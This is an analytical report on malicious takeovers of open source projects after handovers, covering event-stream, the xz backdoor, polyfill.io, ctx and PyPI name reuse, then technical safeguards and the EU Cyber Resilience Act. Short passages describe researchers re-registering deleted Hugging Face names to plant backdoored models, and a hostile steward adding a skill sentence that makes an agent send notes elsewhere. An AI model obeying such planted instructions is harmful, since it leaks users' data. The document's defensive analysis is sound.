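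A user, Ayrton Sparling, reported the strange component on 20 November, according to Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream*. The malicious code was noticed only because it called an outdated cryptography function. npm's security team heard about it on 26 November and removed the bad release. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues date the first announcement to 5 October in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, but npm and Snyk, writing at the time, both put it in late November.

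The package on npm was exactly what its maintainer had published, so release integrity held throughout. Users had also assumed that the maintainer meant them no harm, which no security policy guarantees. If npm had required a second person to approve each release, right9ctrl could not have published the malicious code alone. Users who had pinned their programs to an earlier version were safe as long as they didn't update.

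Tarr agreed for reasons familiar from other abandoned projects. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (dominictarr on GitHub, 2018) wrote that he had made the library for fun, got "literally nothing" from maintaining it, and had shared publishing rights with other people before, which was common practice among npm's early developers. He suggested that users either pay maintainers or help maintain the software they depend on, and he preferred the second. Neither would have helped him in September 2018, because a thief was the only person offering to maintain the library.

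### Two years of useful work

The attacker who took over xz Utils was far more patient. xz is a set of compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of most Linux systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, called it an "unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces the takeover to 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch.

Jia Tan sent more good patches. On 22 April 2022, three days after one of them, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained that "Patches spend years on this mailing list," although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. Someone using the name Dennis Ens then asked whether the Java version still had a maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens sympathized and suggested that he hand part of the work to someone else. Many of the email addresses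 used in these messages appear nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, treats Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan as parts of one campaign.

Jia Tan then gained control a little at a time:

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
| - | - |
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's GitHub organisation |
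| 30 November 2022 | A share of the address that receives bug reports |
| By 30 December 2022 | The right to change the code directly |
| 18 March 2023 | A first release of their own |
| 20 March 2023 | Alerts from Google's automatic bug-finding service |
| 19 January 2024 | The project's web page |

From November 2022, anyone who privately reported a security flaw in xz was also reporting it to the attacker. Yet the handover looks like a good one, with the long overlap between old and new developers that Fehr and colleagues recommend. Most measures of project health would have improved, since xz now had two maintainers and regular releases.

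In February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. The release reached Debian's unstable and testing versions and Fedora's development and beta versions, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Jia Tan was privately urging a Fedora developer to adopt it, and newly created accounts were lobbying Debian to do the same. Collin, apparently in good faith, had just proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel.

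Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database and not a security analyst, found the backdoor on 28 March. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, he was investigating slow response times and later called the discovery accidental. The attack had also nearly failed because on 5 March the developers of systemd, a core part of many Linux systems, accepted a change that removed the link to liblzma that the backdoor needed. They were trimming unnecessary components and knew nothing about the attack.

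A release is supposed to match the project's public source code, but the xz download contained a malicious build script that wasn't in the repository. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, disguised as test files. Jia Tan's signature on the download was valid. A distributor that built xz from the repository would have left out the script and avoided the backdoor, and Arch Linux switched to doing this on the day of the discovery. An attacker who expected this check could have put the script in the repository, where a reviewer might have seen it, but review was not reliable either. In the same month, Jia Tan disabled one of xz's own protections with a tiny typing error. The change lists Collin as committer, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error.

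Collin had kept one asset, the domain tukaani.org, so after the attack he could take the project's website back by deleting a single record.

### A domain for sale

The new steward of polyfill.io bought control of the service. It supplied polyfills, small pieces of code that let old browsers use newer web features. Site owners added one line to their pages, and every visitor's browser then fetched the code from polyfill.io. Willison (2024), in *25th June 2024*, recalls that the Financial Times developed the service and spun it off several years before the sale.

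In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought Polyfill's domain and GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who created the service, told site owners on 25 February to remove it "IMMEDIATELY" and said he had never owned the domain or had any influence over its sale, according to The Record's *Polyfill, Cloudflare trade barbs after reports of supply chain attack* (2024). Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, worried that the buyer was unknown in the industry and had no record of running such a project, so it set up a safe copy before anything had gone wrong.

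On 25 June, Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) revealed that the Polyfill service was sending some mobile visitors to a betting site. People had already complained in the GitHub repository, but somebody quickly removed their complaints. Funnull had bought the repository, where users would report problems, along with the service. Namecheap, the domain's registrar, suspended the domain two days after Sansec's report.

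Estimates of the attack's reach differ widely. Sansec reported more than 100,000 websites, while Cloudflare suggested "tens of millions". Censys' *July 2* (2024) found 384,773 hosts still linking to the service a week after the attack became public, about 62% of them at one German hosting company. One host can serve many websites, and a large website can use many hosts, so the host count isn't directly comparable with the website estimates. None of these figures measures how many visitors the malware redirected.

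Anyone could still copy a clean version of the open source code, but site owners had relied on the polyfill.io domain to keep serving it, and nobody had promised them that the domain's owner wouldn't sell. Hosting their own copy would have protected them. Browsers can also refuse a script that doesn't match a known fingerprint, but polyfill.io sent different code to different browsers, so a single fingerprint would not have worked. A foundation charter like KernelCI's, which keeps the domain with the project, could have prevented the sale.

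Polyfill users had four months' warning, more than users had in any of the other cases. But many acted only after the harm was in the news. On 28 June, Censys counted 80,312 hosts using Cloudflare's copy of Polyfill or a similar one, and four days later it counted 216,504.

The buyer's identity is still uncertain. The American government sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, mainly for supporting investment scams. US Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* says that the company is based in the Philippines, and that in 2024 it bought a repository of code used by web developers and altered it to redirect visitors. In 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock called Funnull a likely "corporate front" for an operation that included North Korean hackers. SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Impacting 100k Sites Linked to North Korea* reports that the evidence came from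 a hacker's own infected computer, which held passwords for Funnull's systems. A careful seller could have seen, as Cloudflare did, that the buyer had no track record, but could hardly have discovered the suspected link to North Korea.

The security consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the domain came back online in late May 2026. Sites that had never removed the old line began showing visitors a login box, and any password typed into it might have gone to the domain's owner.

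### Names that nobody holds

An attacker can also take over a package by registering the expired domain of its owner's email address. The Python package ctx had its last genuine release in December 2014, and its owner's email domain expired in December 2016, according to CrowdStrike's *Detecting Poisoned Python Packages*. On 14 May 2022 somebody registered that domain, recreated the address and asked PyPI to reset the password. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* shows that the reset took 12 minutes and that the first malicious version appeared 26 minutes later.

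ctx is a borderline case, since the attacker impersonated an absent owner and nobody handed the project over. It belongs here because there was no active steward to notice. The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that ran them until 24 May, when several people reported the takeover. Python Security estimates 27,000 malicious downloads but attributes most of the increase to mirrors, which copy everything on PyPI automatically.

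Two-step login on the owner's account would probably have stopped the attack, as would a check for lapsed email domains, which PyPI has since introduced. Users could have protected themselves by pinning both the version number and the file's hash. Pinning the version number alone was not enough, because on 21 May the attacker removed the genuine 0.1.2 and uploaded altered files under the same number.

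Owners who delete a project from PyPI leave its name open to attack, because anyone else may then register it. JFrog, which sells security tools, tested this in *Revival Hijack* with a harmless package of its own and found that Python's installer offered the replacement as an ordinary update, with no warning that the owner had changed. JFrog counted about 120,000 available names. More than 22,000 of them had belonged to packages with over 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity, and owners were removing about 309 packages a month.

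On 27 March 2024, the owner of pingdomv3, a package for a website monitoring service, published a final version that told users to stop using the package. Three days later, the owner deleted the project. Someone else took the name almost at once and released the same code as a "redevelopment". On 12 April, the new owner added malicious code. JFrog's scanner, which treats a change of owner as a warning sign, detected it the same day, and PyPI removed the package and blocked the name. Archiving the project instead of deleting it would also have warned users, and would have prevented anyone else from taking the name.

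To protect other users, JFrog registered the most popular free names and published empty packages under them. These were downloaded almost 200,000 times in three months, which JFrog presents as evidence of a huge threat. But about nine-tenths of the downloads were of one package, jaydebeapi3, which a popular programming tool was still recommending by mistake. Each of the others in JFrog's top ten had fewer than 8,000 downloads.

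JFrog wants PyPI to stop releasing the names of deleted packages for reuse altogether. PyPI replied that its users had debated the policy since 2022 without reaching a conclusion, and that it warns owners before they delete anything. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, noted in March that names could still be reused, citing a package called umap.

AI models have had the same problem. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could re-register the name of a deleted account on Hugging Face. Google and Microsoft offered their cloud customers models from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered some of these account names, uploaded models under the old names, and got their own code running on both companies' platforms. This was a demonstration, and they later removed the backdoor they had put in the Google model. Google now scans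 daily for models whose accounts have disappeared.

Legitimate transfers are harder to protect. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so users don't have to change anything. But if the buyer then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name, and the stranger's models take precedence over the redirect. The buyer could prevent this by keeping the empty account.

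### Agent tools

The best-known malicious MCP server, postmark-mcp, became harmful without a change of owner. It was an npm package with about 1,500 downloads a week that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service with no connection to the package. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that version 1.0.16 secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to the package's developer, who had published 15 earlier versions without this code. Checking for a change of owner wouldn't have revealed the risk, but users who checked with Postmark would have learned that the package wasn't official.

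As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented case of an agent, an MCP server or a skill (a set of instructions that teaches an agent a task) turning malicious after passing to a new steward. One reason may be that agent tools are so new. An attacker can also publish a useful-looking tool within hours, as postmark-mcp's developer could have done, and may see little point in spending two years taking over an existing one. That could change as users become warier of unknown tools, because an established name would then be more useful to an attacker.

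The change of publishers behind AutoGen's package showed that new stewards already have the opportunity to turn an agent against its users. A hostile steward might not need to hide any code. They could make approval optional in a routine update, or add a sentence to a skill telling the agent to send its notes to a new address. A scanner that looks for suspicious programs might not flag either change.

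### Who notices, and how rare this is

The takeovers stayed hidden for very different lengths of time:

| Software | From harmful release to discovery | Who noticed |
| - | - | - |
| polyfill.io | Up to four months | Users who complained, then a security company |
| event-stream | 72 days | A user |
| xz Utils | 33 days | A database developer |
| ctx | 10 days | Several people outside the project |
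| pingdomv3 | Less than a day | An automated scanner |

Nobody inside any of these projects raised the alarm. The attacker was in charge, the owner had left, or the remaining maintainer, Collin, trusted a colleague of two years. The axios attacker, by comparison, had about three hours. Five cases are too few for a firm comparison, and scanning has improved since 2018, but it makes sense that an attack lasts longer when the person who would normally stop it is carrying it out.

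Known takeovers are very rare compared with neglect. Miller and colleagues found thousands of abandoned packages on npm between 2015 and 2020, while the best-known malicious handover on npm in that period is event-stream. Neglect also affects packages that still have maintainers. Mens and Decan cite a study of 356,283 active npm packages in which 20% still brought in flaws that had been fixed upstream more than a year earlier. In 2024 Cox described xz as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open source software. That seems to overlook event-stream, but it suggests how few examples there were.

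The count includes only discovered takeovers, and two of the five came to light because a program behaved slightly oddly, so there could be others. A takeover can also do more damage than an unfixed flaw, because an attacker has to find and reach each machine with the flaw, whereas a hostile steward's update goes to every user who accepts it. For most projects, neglect is still a much more likely danger than a takeover. Neglect also leads to takeovers, since Tarr and Collin were both short of time or interest when someone offered to help.

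### The cost of distrusting newcomers

If maintainers respond to these cases by refusing strangers, more projects will die. Newcomers helped with nearly half of the recoveries that Avelino and colleagues studied. Nearly all such volunteers presumably meant well, and Tarr thought right9ctrl "was actually trying to help me". In *Stamping on Event-Stream*, Wayne warns against blaming one person, arguing that a single root cause is appealing but illusory.

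Mens and Decan recommend rigorous vetting, which would have helped in some cases but not in others. A request for references might have put off right9ctrl, although Tarr had no reason to check them for a library he didn't use. Jia Tan would have passed almost any test based on past work. Checking identities would exclude honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous, and it is far from foolproof. The computer that linked North Korea to polyfill.io also held evidence that a North Korean operative had got a job at Gate, a cryptocurrency exchange with strong reasons to check its staff.

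It is more practical to limit what any one maintainer can do, new or old. A newcomer could fix bugs for years without being able to publish a release alone, and the project would still get nearly all the benefit of their work. OpenClaw already involves a second person in each release, but most projects depend on one developer and would have trouble finding another. For a maintainer in Tarr's position, the safest choice may be to archive the project, keep the name and let a willing stranger start a fork, which users would have to choose to adopt.

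## Which technical controls still hold when the people change?

A project can use software to limit what one maintainer can do, so that the limit doesn't depend on everyone meaning well. A new steward can switch off the controls that belong to the project, but those that belong to a package registry or to users stay in place whoever is in charge.

### Three keys out of five

A program that updates itself can check each new version against a signing key it already trusts. If one person holds that key, they can hand the project to anybody. The Update Framework (TUF), a public design for secure update systems, lets a project divide this power. "Root" keys determine which other keys may sign releases, and the project sets how many root keys must sign any change.

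Each copy of the software comes with a numbered file that lists the trusted root keys. To change the keys, their holders publish the next file in the series, and the updater does the following:

1. It downloads the file numbered one higher than the file it trusts.
2. It checks that enough of the old keys signed the new file to meet the old threshold.
3. It checks that enough of the new keys signed it to meet the new threshold.
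4. If either check fails, it discards the file and keeps trusting the old keys. Otherwise it trusts the new file and looks for the next one.

A computer that has been off for two years goes through every handover in turn and can't skip one.

If Ana holds an agent's only root key, she can hand control to Fay once they have both signed a file that replaces Ana's key with Fay's. If Ana and four other people hold one key each and the threshold is three, she needs two of them to agree to the handover.

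| | One key | Three of five keys |
| - | - | - |
| Who can hand the project over alone | Ana | Nobody |
| Who can hand it over together | – | Any three, even if the other two object |
| Chance that a thief gets enough keys | 5% | 0.12% |
| Lost keys that leave the project stuck | 1 | 3 |

The percentages assume that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. With $p = 0.05$, the chance that a thief gets at least three of the five is:

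$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k} \approx 0.0012$$

Key thefts may be roughly independent of each other, but key handovers are not, because a company that employs three of the five key holders may only have to ask. TUF has no equivalent of KernelCI's limit of one vote per company.

The three signers can also name Fay as the only new key holder, with a threshold of one. Fay could then pass the project on alone, so the old group's protection would last for only one handover. Three holders could also give Fay copies of their keys, and users' machines would not detect the change because the updater checks only the keys, not who holds them.

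The holders of the root keys decide who may sign releases, but a separate threshold sets how many signatures a release needs. If that threshold is one, anyone with a release key can publish alone. A registry that uses TUF for many projects can hold the root keys itself and delegate each project's files to its developers. It can then replace a developer's key without that developer's signature, so the registry's transfer rules matter more than the old maintainers' consent.

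### Publishing from a registered repository

Trusted publishing removes the password from the release process. The package owner tells the registry which repository and automated build process may publish. When that process runs, it gets a short-lived proof of identity from its host, such as GitHub. The registry accepts the release if the proof matches the owner's settings. npm has offered this since July 2025, according to GitHub (2025), and produces provenance automatically.

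Provenance is a signed record of where a release came from, including the repository and the build process. SLSA is a widely used framework for such records. Sigstore, a signing service, issues certificates that last only minutes, so maintainers have no long-term key to protect or pass on. According to Sigstore, Python projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool get signed records by default.

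These controls tie a package to a repository, so whoever controls the repository can publish the package. If goose had published this way, its move from Block's account to aaif-goose would have appeared in the records. The sale of a whole GitHub account, like Polyfill's, would not appear there, because the repository's address stays the same. A new owner can also turn trusted publishing off or point it at another repository. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, warns of this and adds that people with direct access to an npm package can still publish with an ordinary token.

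The records are useful after an attack. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* (Martin-Jones) credits them with helping investigators trace the 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. But two of the malicious Ultralytics versions came through the project's own build process, so they would have had genuine records. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

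Adoption looks high or low depending on which packages a study counts. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 Python projects use trusted publishing. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024, while *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) covers whole registries, including packages that nobody has updated for years.

| What was counted | Share | Source |
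| - | - | - |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 through trusted publishing | More than 20% | PyPI |
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 with a signed record | 17% | PyPI |
| Popular npm packages with provenance | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with provenance | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| All packages with a record for their latest release, in four registries | 2.0% to 6.6% | Solarin and colleagues |

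Users of pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, can also turn on a setting that rejects any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. A single release of semver, a library that compares version numbers, caused 14 of the failures. In 2023 a maintainer had copied a security fix back to an old line of semver and published it by hand, without provenance, so pnpm treats the release as a "possible package takeover".

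The setting therefore penalized a maintainer for supporting users of an old version, which is one of the promises a good successor should keep. It would also do little to stop a bad successor. In a replay of 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen credentials, the rule caught 17, and Santos-Grueiro judged that the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. A legitimate new owner could add such evidence without stealing credentials.

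### Rebuilding the release

Provenance records which source code went into a release. If the build is reproducible, an independent person can check that record by rebuilding the program from the public code and comparing the result with the published file. This could have exposed xz's hidden build script.

Solarin and colleagues tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages in four registries. Their program looked for the right version of the source, built it with the registry's standard tools and compared the two files, ignoring harmless differences such as documentation. For packages without provenance, the results were poor:

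| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Of those, matching | Matching overall |
| - | - | - | - |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | About 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | About 32% |

npm packages with provenance did about twice as well overall. But when the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without using the record, it added at most 3.6 percentage points in any registry. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have tidier builds anyway.

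Most mismatches that the researchers examined had innocent causes, such as a slightly newer build tool. A mismatch on npm or PyPI today is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and someone must still investigate it. Google's OSS Rebuild service rebuilds popular packages, but in a comparison on 600 widely used packages it verified only 26%, while the researchers' program verified 55%. Neither tool would detect a harmful change that a steward puts in the public source, because the rebuilt file will contain the same change.

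### A second person

Requiring two people for each release is an obvious safeguard after event-stream, and npm now offers something close to it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue where a finished release waits until a maintainer approves it. Approval requires two-factor authentication, and since September it has also had to wait for a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

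npm's approval step stops a hijacked build process from publishing unattended. But npm's instructions don't require the approver to be someone other than the submitter, so a lone successor can do both. npm is also introducing batches, which let a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one code. This is convenient for large projects but makes careful review of each package less likely.

A project can set its own rule that two people must approve every code change and release, as OpenClaw does for releases. That rule constrains a new junior maintainer but not a new steward, who can remove the second person's access or appoint a friend. It would survive a change of steward only if someone outside the project enforced it, such as a registry that required two named approvers and delayed any change to who they are.

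### Waiting periods and pinned versions

Users set some controls themselves, so no steward can switch them off. The simplest is to wait before installing a new release. RedMonk, an analyst firm, notes that npm's installer now supports a minimum package age. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, although it will still install a release less than a day old if no older one fits.

Waiting before installing new releases works very well against stolen passwords. The malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a week would have kept out 40.

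Waiting works less well against hostile handovers, which tend to stay hidden for longer. A week's wait would have protected users from pingdomv3, but not from event-stream, xz or the first bad version of ctx. Waiting also delays security fixes, which matters for an agent exposed to the internet. A sensible rule would let an urgent fix through early, after someone has checked it.

Pinning goes further and keeps the same version until the user chooses another. npm never allows a package name and version to be reused, so nobody can replace a pinned version with different code. Python users also need to pin the file's hash, as the ctx takeover showed.

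An agent pinned to an old version keeps its old defaults whatever the new steward does. It also keeps its old flaws, and unfixed flaws would soon accumulate in an agent like OpenClaw. Pinning gives a user time to judge a new steward, but few people could safely rely on it for long.

### What registries tell users about a new owner

According to npm's *Transferring a package from a user account to another user account*, an owner can hand over a package by inviting the new maintainer and, once they have accepted, removing themselves. The instructions don't mention any review by npm or notice to the package's users. Packages whose names begin with an account name can't move to another account, so the new owner must start a new package that users have to choose to adopt, although the original account itself could still change hands.

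PyPI's *Name Retention* allows an abandoned project's name to be reclaimed only after administrators have tried to reach the owner at least three times over six weeks. The project must also have had no release for a year and no sign of the owner on its home page. Someone who wants to continue the project must show improvements in their own fork and explain why a different name wouldn't do. PyPI will never reassign a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach.

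PyPI also does not decide which of two former collaborators should keep a project's name, so after a split like AutoGen's, the name normally stays with whoever controls the package. PyPI handled more than 500 name requests in 2025 and first looked at them in under a week on average, after earlier having a nine-month backlog.

npm is stricter about inactivity. npm's *Dispute Resolution* doesn't accept claims based on it, and npm may refuse even a valid claim if the transfer would put users at risk. This protects users from strangers who want a trusted name, but it leaves honest successors dependent on the old owner.

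Deleted names are still a weak point on PyPI. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed limiting deletions but was withdrawn in September 2025, partly because a formal Python proposal seemed the wrong place to set PyPI's policy.

PyPI's rules for reclaiming names don't mention telling users about a transfer either. After event-stream, npm's *The security risks of changing package owners* discussed requiring a package to raise its major version number when it gets a new maintainer. Most projects accept minor updates automatically but not major ones, so their developers would have had to opt in to the new maintainer's releases. npm saw two difficulties. It would have to decide whether adding one maintainer to a team counts as a change of owner, and an urgent fix from the new maintainer would look like a disruptive upgrade. npm's current transfer instructions don't include this rule.

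Anyone can instead build an alert for releases from new accounts, since npm publicly shows which account published each release. PyPI does so only for uploads with a signed record. Such an alert would have caught none of the 21 stolen-credential releases on npm for which Santos-Grueiro could identify the publisher, because the attackers used the existing maintainers' accounts. It works better for handovers, and would have flagged event-stream's first release under its new maintainer, right9ctrl, who had a separate account. But it would also flag every honest volunteer's first release, so users would soon learn to ignore it unless it came with some reason for concern.

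Developers can also transfer a Chrome extension to another account, and users normally hear nothing about it. But browsers handle permissions better than package registries do. If an update asks for significant new powers, such as reading every web page, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, and Firefox keeps the old version running. The new owner can't turn this check off because it is part of the browser. However, an extension that already has permission to read every page can start sending those pages to a new address without requesting new permissions. Many agents have similarly broad access from the day people install them.

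### Distributions and paid support

Linux distributions put another group of people between the steward and the user. Debian builds its packages on its own machines from signed source code, as Solarin and colleagues describe, and a Debian maintainer decides when to take a new version. That maintainer could keep an agent's approval prompt on after upstream switched it off. Debian did something similar when it patched old versions of Firefox.

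These checks have a mixed record. Nobody at Debian or Fedora caught the xz backdoor by reviewing the code, and it stayed out of their stable releases mainly because those releases adopt new software slowly.

Companies also sell long-term support. Red Hat, for example, maintains each major version of its enterprise Linux for about ten years. A contract with a company that has staff to do the work is a much stronger commitment than a sentence in SECURITY.md, but it covers only what the company ships and gives other users no rights.

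Neither arrangement fits today's agents well. An agent that changes weekly is hard to freeze for two years, and someone would have to adapt hundreds of fixes to the frozen version. People who install an agent directly from npm or PyPI also bypass the distribution. A slowly updated, separately maintained edition would still suit hospitals or banks, which can afford it.

### A weaker default in a genuine update

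Suppose the legitimate new steward of an agent like Codex turns network access on by default. Three of five key holders sign the release, and a second maintainer approves it. It comes from the registered repository with correct provenance, and an independent rebuild matches. The malware scan finds nothing, and no one reports a problem during a week's wait. The release rightly passes every check because it is what the steward meant to publish. None of these controls compares the agent's behaviour with what earlier stewards promised.

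A public test of default permissions could make that comparison. The tester would install each release on a clean machine, leave the default settings unchanged, and replace the language model with a short script that always requests the same actions, such as deleting a file, contacting an outside server or answering a stranger's message. The tester would record whether the agent acted, asked for permission or refused, and compare the results with those for the previous release. The script matters because a real model might try to delete the file on one run and not on the next, whatever the default was.

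Outsiders could run such a test with little effort and without the steward's help. It would miss any action not on its list. It also wouldn't show whether a change was for the worse, since a project might remove a prompt because a new sandbox made it unnecessary. A person would have to read the results, but only when something had changed.

It is unclear whether any agent project offers such a test, or promises notice and a delay before it loosens a default. OpenClaw did some of this in spring 2026, when it ran complete tests of the agent's behaviour on every proposed change. But a steward who controls both the default and the test can change them together. The Agentic AI Foundation or a registry would be a better host for the test, because a project's new steward couldn't edit the results.

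Advance notice and a delay would be easier to apply to changes of defaults than to changes of owner. A project could announce a looser default 30 days ahead and ship it only in a new major version, while releasing stricter defaults and security fixes immediately. Urgent patches would then not be held up, which was npm's worry. The public test could also settle most arguments about what counts as looser.

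An installer could enforce the rule as browsers do. TUF already lets a project attach extra signed information to each file, so a release could carry a list of its default permissions. If the list grew, the installer would stop and ask the user. The steward could publish a false list, but the public test would contradict it. The check would have to be in npm, pip or the operating system, because a steward could remove it from the agent's own updater in one release and widen the permissions in the next.

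Agents could also save their default settings to the user's own settings file at installation. Later changes to the defaults would then affect only new users. A steward could still write code that ignored the file, but a reviewer would be far more likely to notice that than a changed default. A separately maintained sandbox, such as NVIDIA's, would still apply whether the steward changed the defaults or ignored the file.

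## Which laws bind a later steward?

A new steward who loosens a default safety setting in a genuine release can pass every technical check and still break the law. European law now imposes security duties on some software suppliers. The United States has no general equivalent, so users there depend on consumer protection law, charity law and contracts, none of which were written with open source handovers in mind.

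### Manufacturers and stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The main European law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It defines an open-source software steward as "a legal person, other than a manufacturer", that systematically supports the development of particular open source products intended for commercial activities, and "ensures the viability of those products". A legal person is an organisation, such as a company or foundation, and one that fits this definition is a "legal steward". An individual who runs a project alone controls it but can't be a steward in this sense, as OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out.

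A manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even free of charge. The Act covers manufacturers only when they supply the product as part of a commercial activity. This includes selling the software, charging more than cost for support, and using free software to earn money from other services. A project doesn't become commercial just because companies fund it or it publishes regular releases.

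| Duty | Manufacturer | Legal steward | Individual who makes no profit from the project |
| - | - | - | - |
| Fix flaws | Yes, normally for at least five years | No, but must have a policy that encourages developers to do so | No |
| Ship secure defaults | Yes | No | No |
| Report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Since September 2026 | From December 2027, if involved in development | No |
| Fines for breaking the rules | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

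Article 24 requires the legal steward to have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages the project's developers to develop securely and handle vulnerabilities effectively. The steward must cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the Act and show them the policy if they ask. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a break-in on its build servers.

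The Act goes further than the Linux Foundation charters, which leave a security policy optional. From December 2027, a foundation that counts as a legal steward can't drop its policy when new people take over. But the Act sets no deadline for fixes and no support period for stewards, so new leaders could replace a seven-day promise with a vaguer one and still comply. An authority that finds no adequate policy can order the foundation to correct this but can't fine it, and the Act's preamble says member states should not impose other financial penalties.

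Manufacturers have much heavier duties. They must assess a product's risks and ship it without known exploitable flaws. Where their risk assessment makes this applicable, they must also ship it in a "secure by default configuration". They must fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period, which lasts at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

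During the support period, a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version may fix only the latest one, provided that users can move to it free of charge and don't have to pay to adapt their equipment or other software. Customers are therefore not guaranteed five years of fixes for the version they first installed. This exception suits agents, which change quickly, but a customer may have to accept new behaviour to get a security fix. The new version must also have secure defaults, but the manufacturer initially decides what counts as secure, and under the Act this standard doesn't depend on whether an earlier owner promised something stricter.

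### What has applied since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products when they learn that attackers are exploiting it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the full notification. These rules also cover products already on the market. Small firms must meet the 24-hour deadline, but authorities can't fine them for missing it.

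Legal stewards do not have to report yet, because their duty comes from Article 24, which applies from 11 December 2027 with most of the Act. The article requiring manufacturers to report took effect earlier. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) confirms that stewards have no reporting duty yet, but warns open source projects to expect messages from manufacturers who trace an exploited flaw to one of their components. The manufacturer remains responsible for the report. Messages that include a patch could help a project with two maintainers, but others could add to its work.

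On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act that covers open source software, support periods and "substantial modification", with 67 practical examples. The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding and links it to the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Neither the guidance nor the Omnibus has moved the Act's main date of December 2027. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, a September review for the French site LinuxFr.org, Fermigier (2026) noted that the EU had still not published any harmonised standards, the technical documents that manufacturers can follow to show that they comply.

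### One agent, three handovers

Suppose a company, Alder, starts selling subscriptions to an open source agent in March 2028. Alder promises in its security policy to fix critical flaws within seven days, and the agent asks the user before deleting a file. Alder sets March 2033 as the end of support. In June 2028 it gives the project to a foundation that sells nothing. Hana, a hobbyist, dislikes the foundation's plans and starts a fork, which she distributes for free. Birch, a software firm, builds an office assistant on Hana's fork and sells it.

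| Who | Role under the Act | What they owe |
| - | - | - |
| Alder, before the donation | Manufacturer | Secure defaults, fixes and reports |
| Alder, after the donation | Still the manufacturer of what it sold | Fixes until March 2033, and reports |
| The foundation | Legal steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities, and reports on exploited flaws if it takes part in development |
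| Hana | None | Nothing |
| Birch | Manufacturer | Secure defaults, fixes and reports for its whole product, including Hana's code |

Nobody in the table has a legal duty to meet the seven-day deadline. Alder and Birch must fix flaws "without delay", which might mean two days for one flaw and a month for another. They also have no legal duty to keep the approval prompt itself. Birch might decide that a sandbox is safe enough without it, and an authority would judge that decision against the Act, not against Alder's old policy.

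The duties therefore depend on a steward's role, not on what the steward has promised. If Hana began selling her fork for profit, she would become a manufacturer, although she had never promised anyone anything. If Birch stopped selling its assistant and published the code for free, it would owe nothing to people who first downloaded the code after that, but it would still have to support its existing customers.

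On the wording of the Act, donating the repository doesn't cancel Alder's duty to customers who already have the agent. But if the foundation now holds the signing keys and update channel, Alder needs the foundation's permission to send those customers a fix. A sensible company would keep a right to publish security updates until 2033, or get the foundation to agree in writing to publish them. If Alder went out of business instead, the Act would only require it to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users beforehand.

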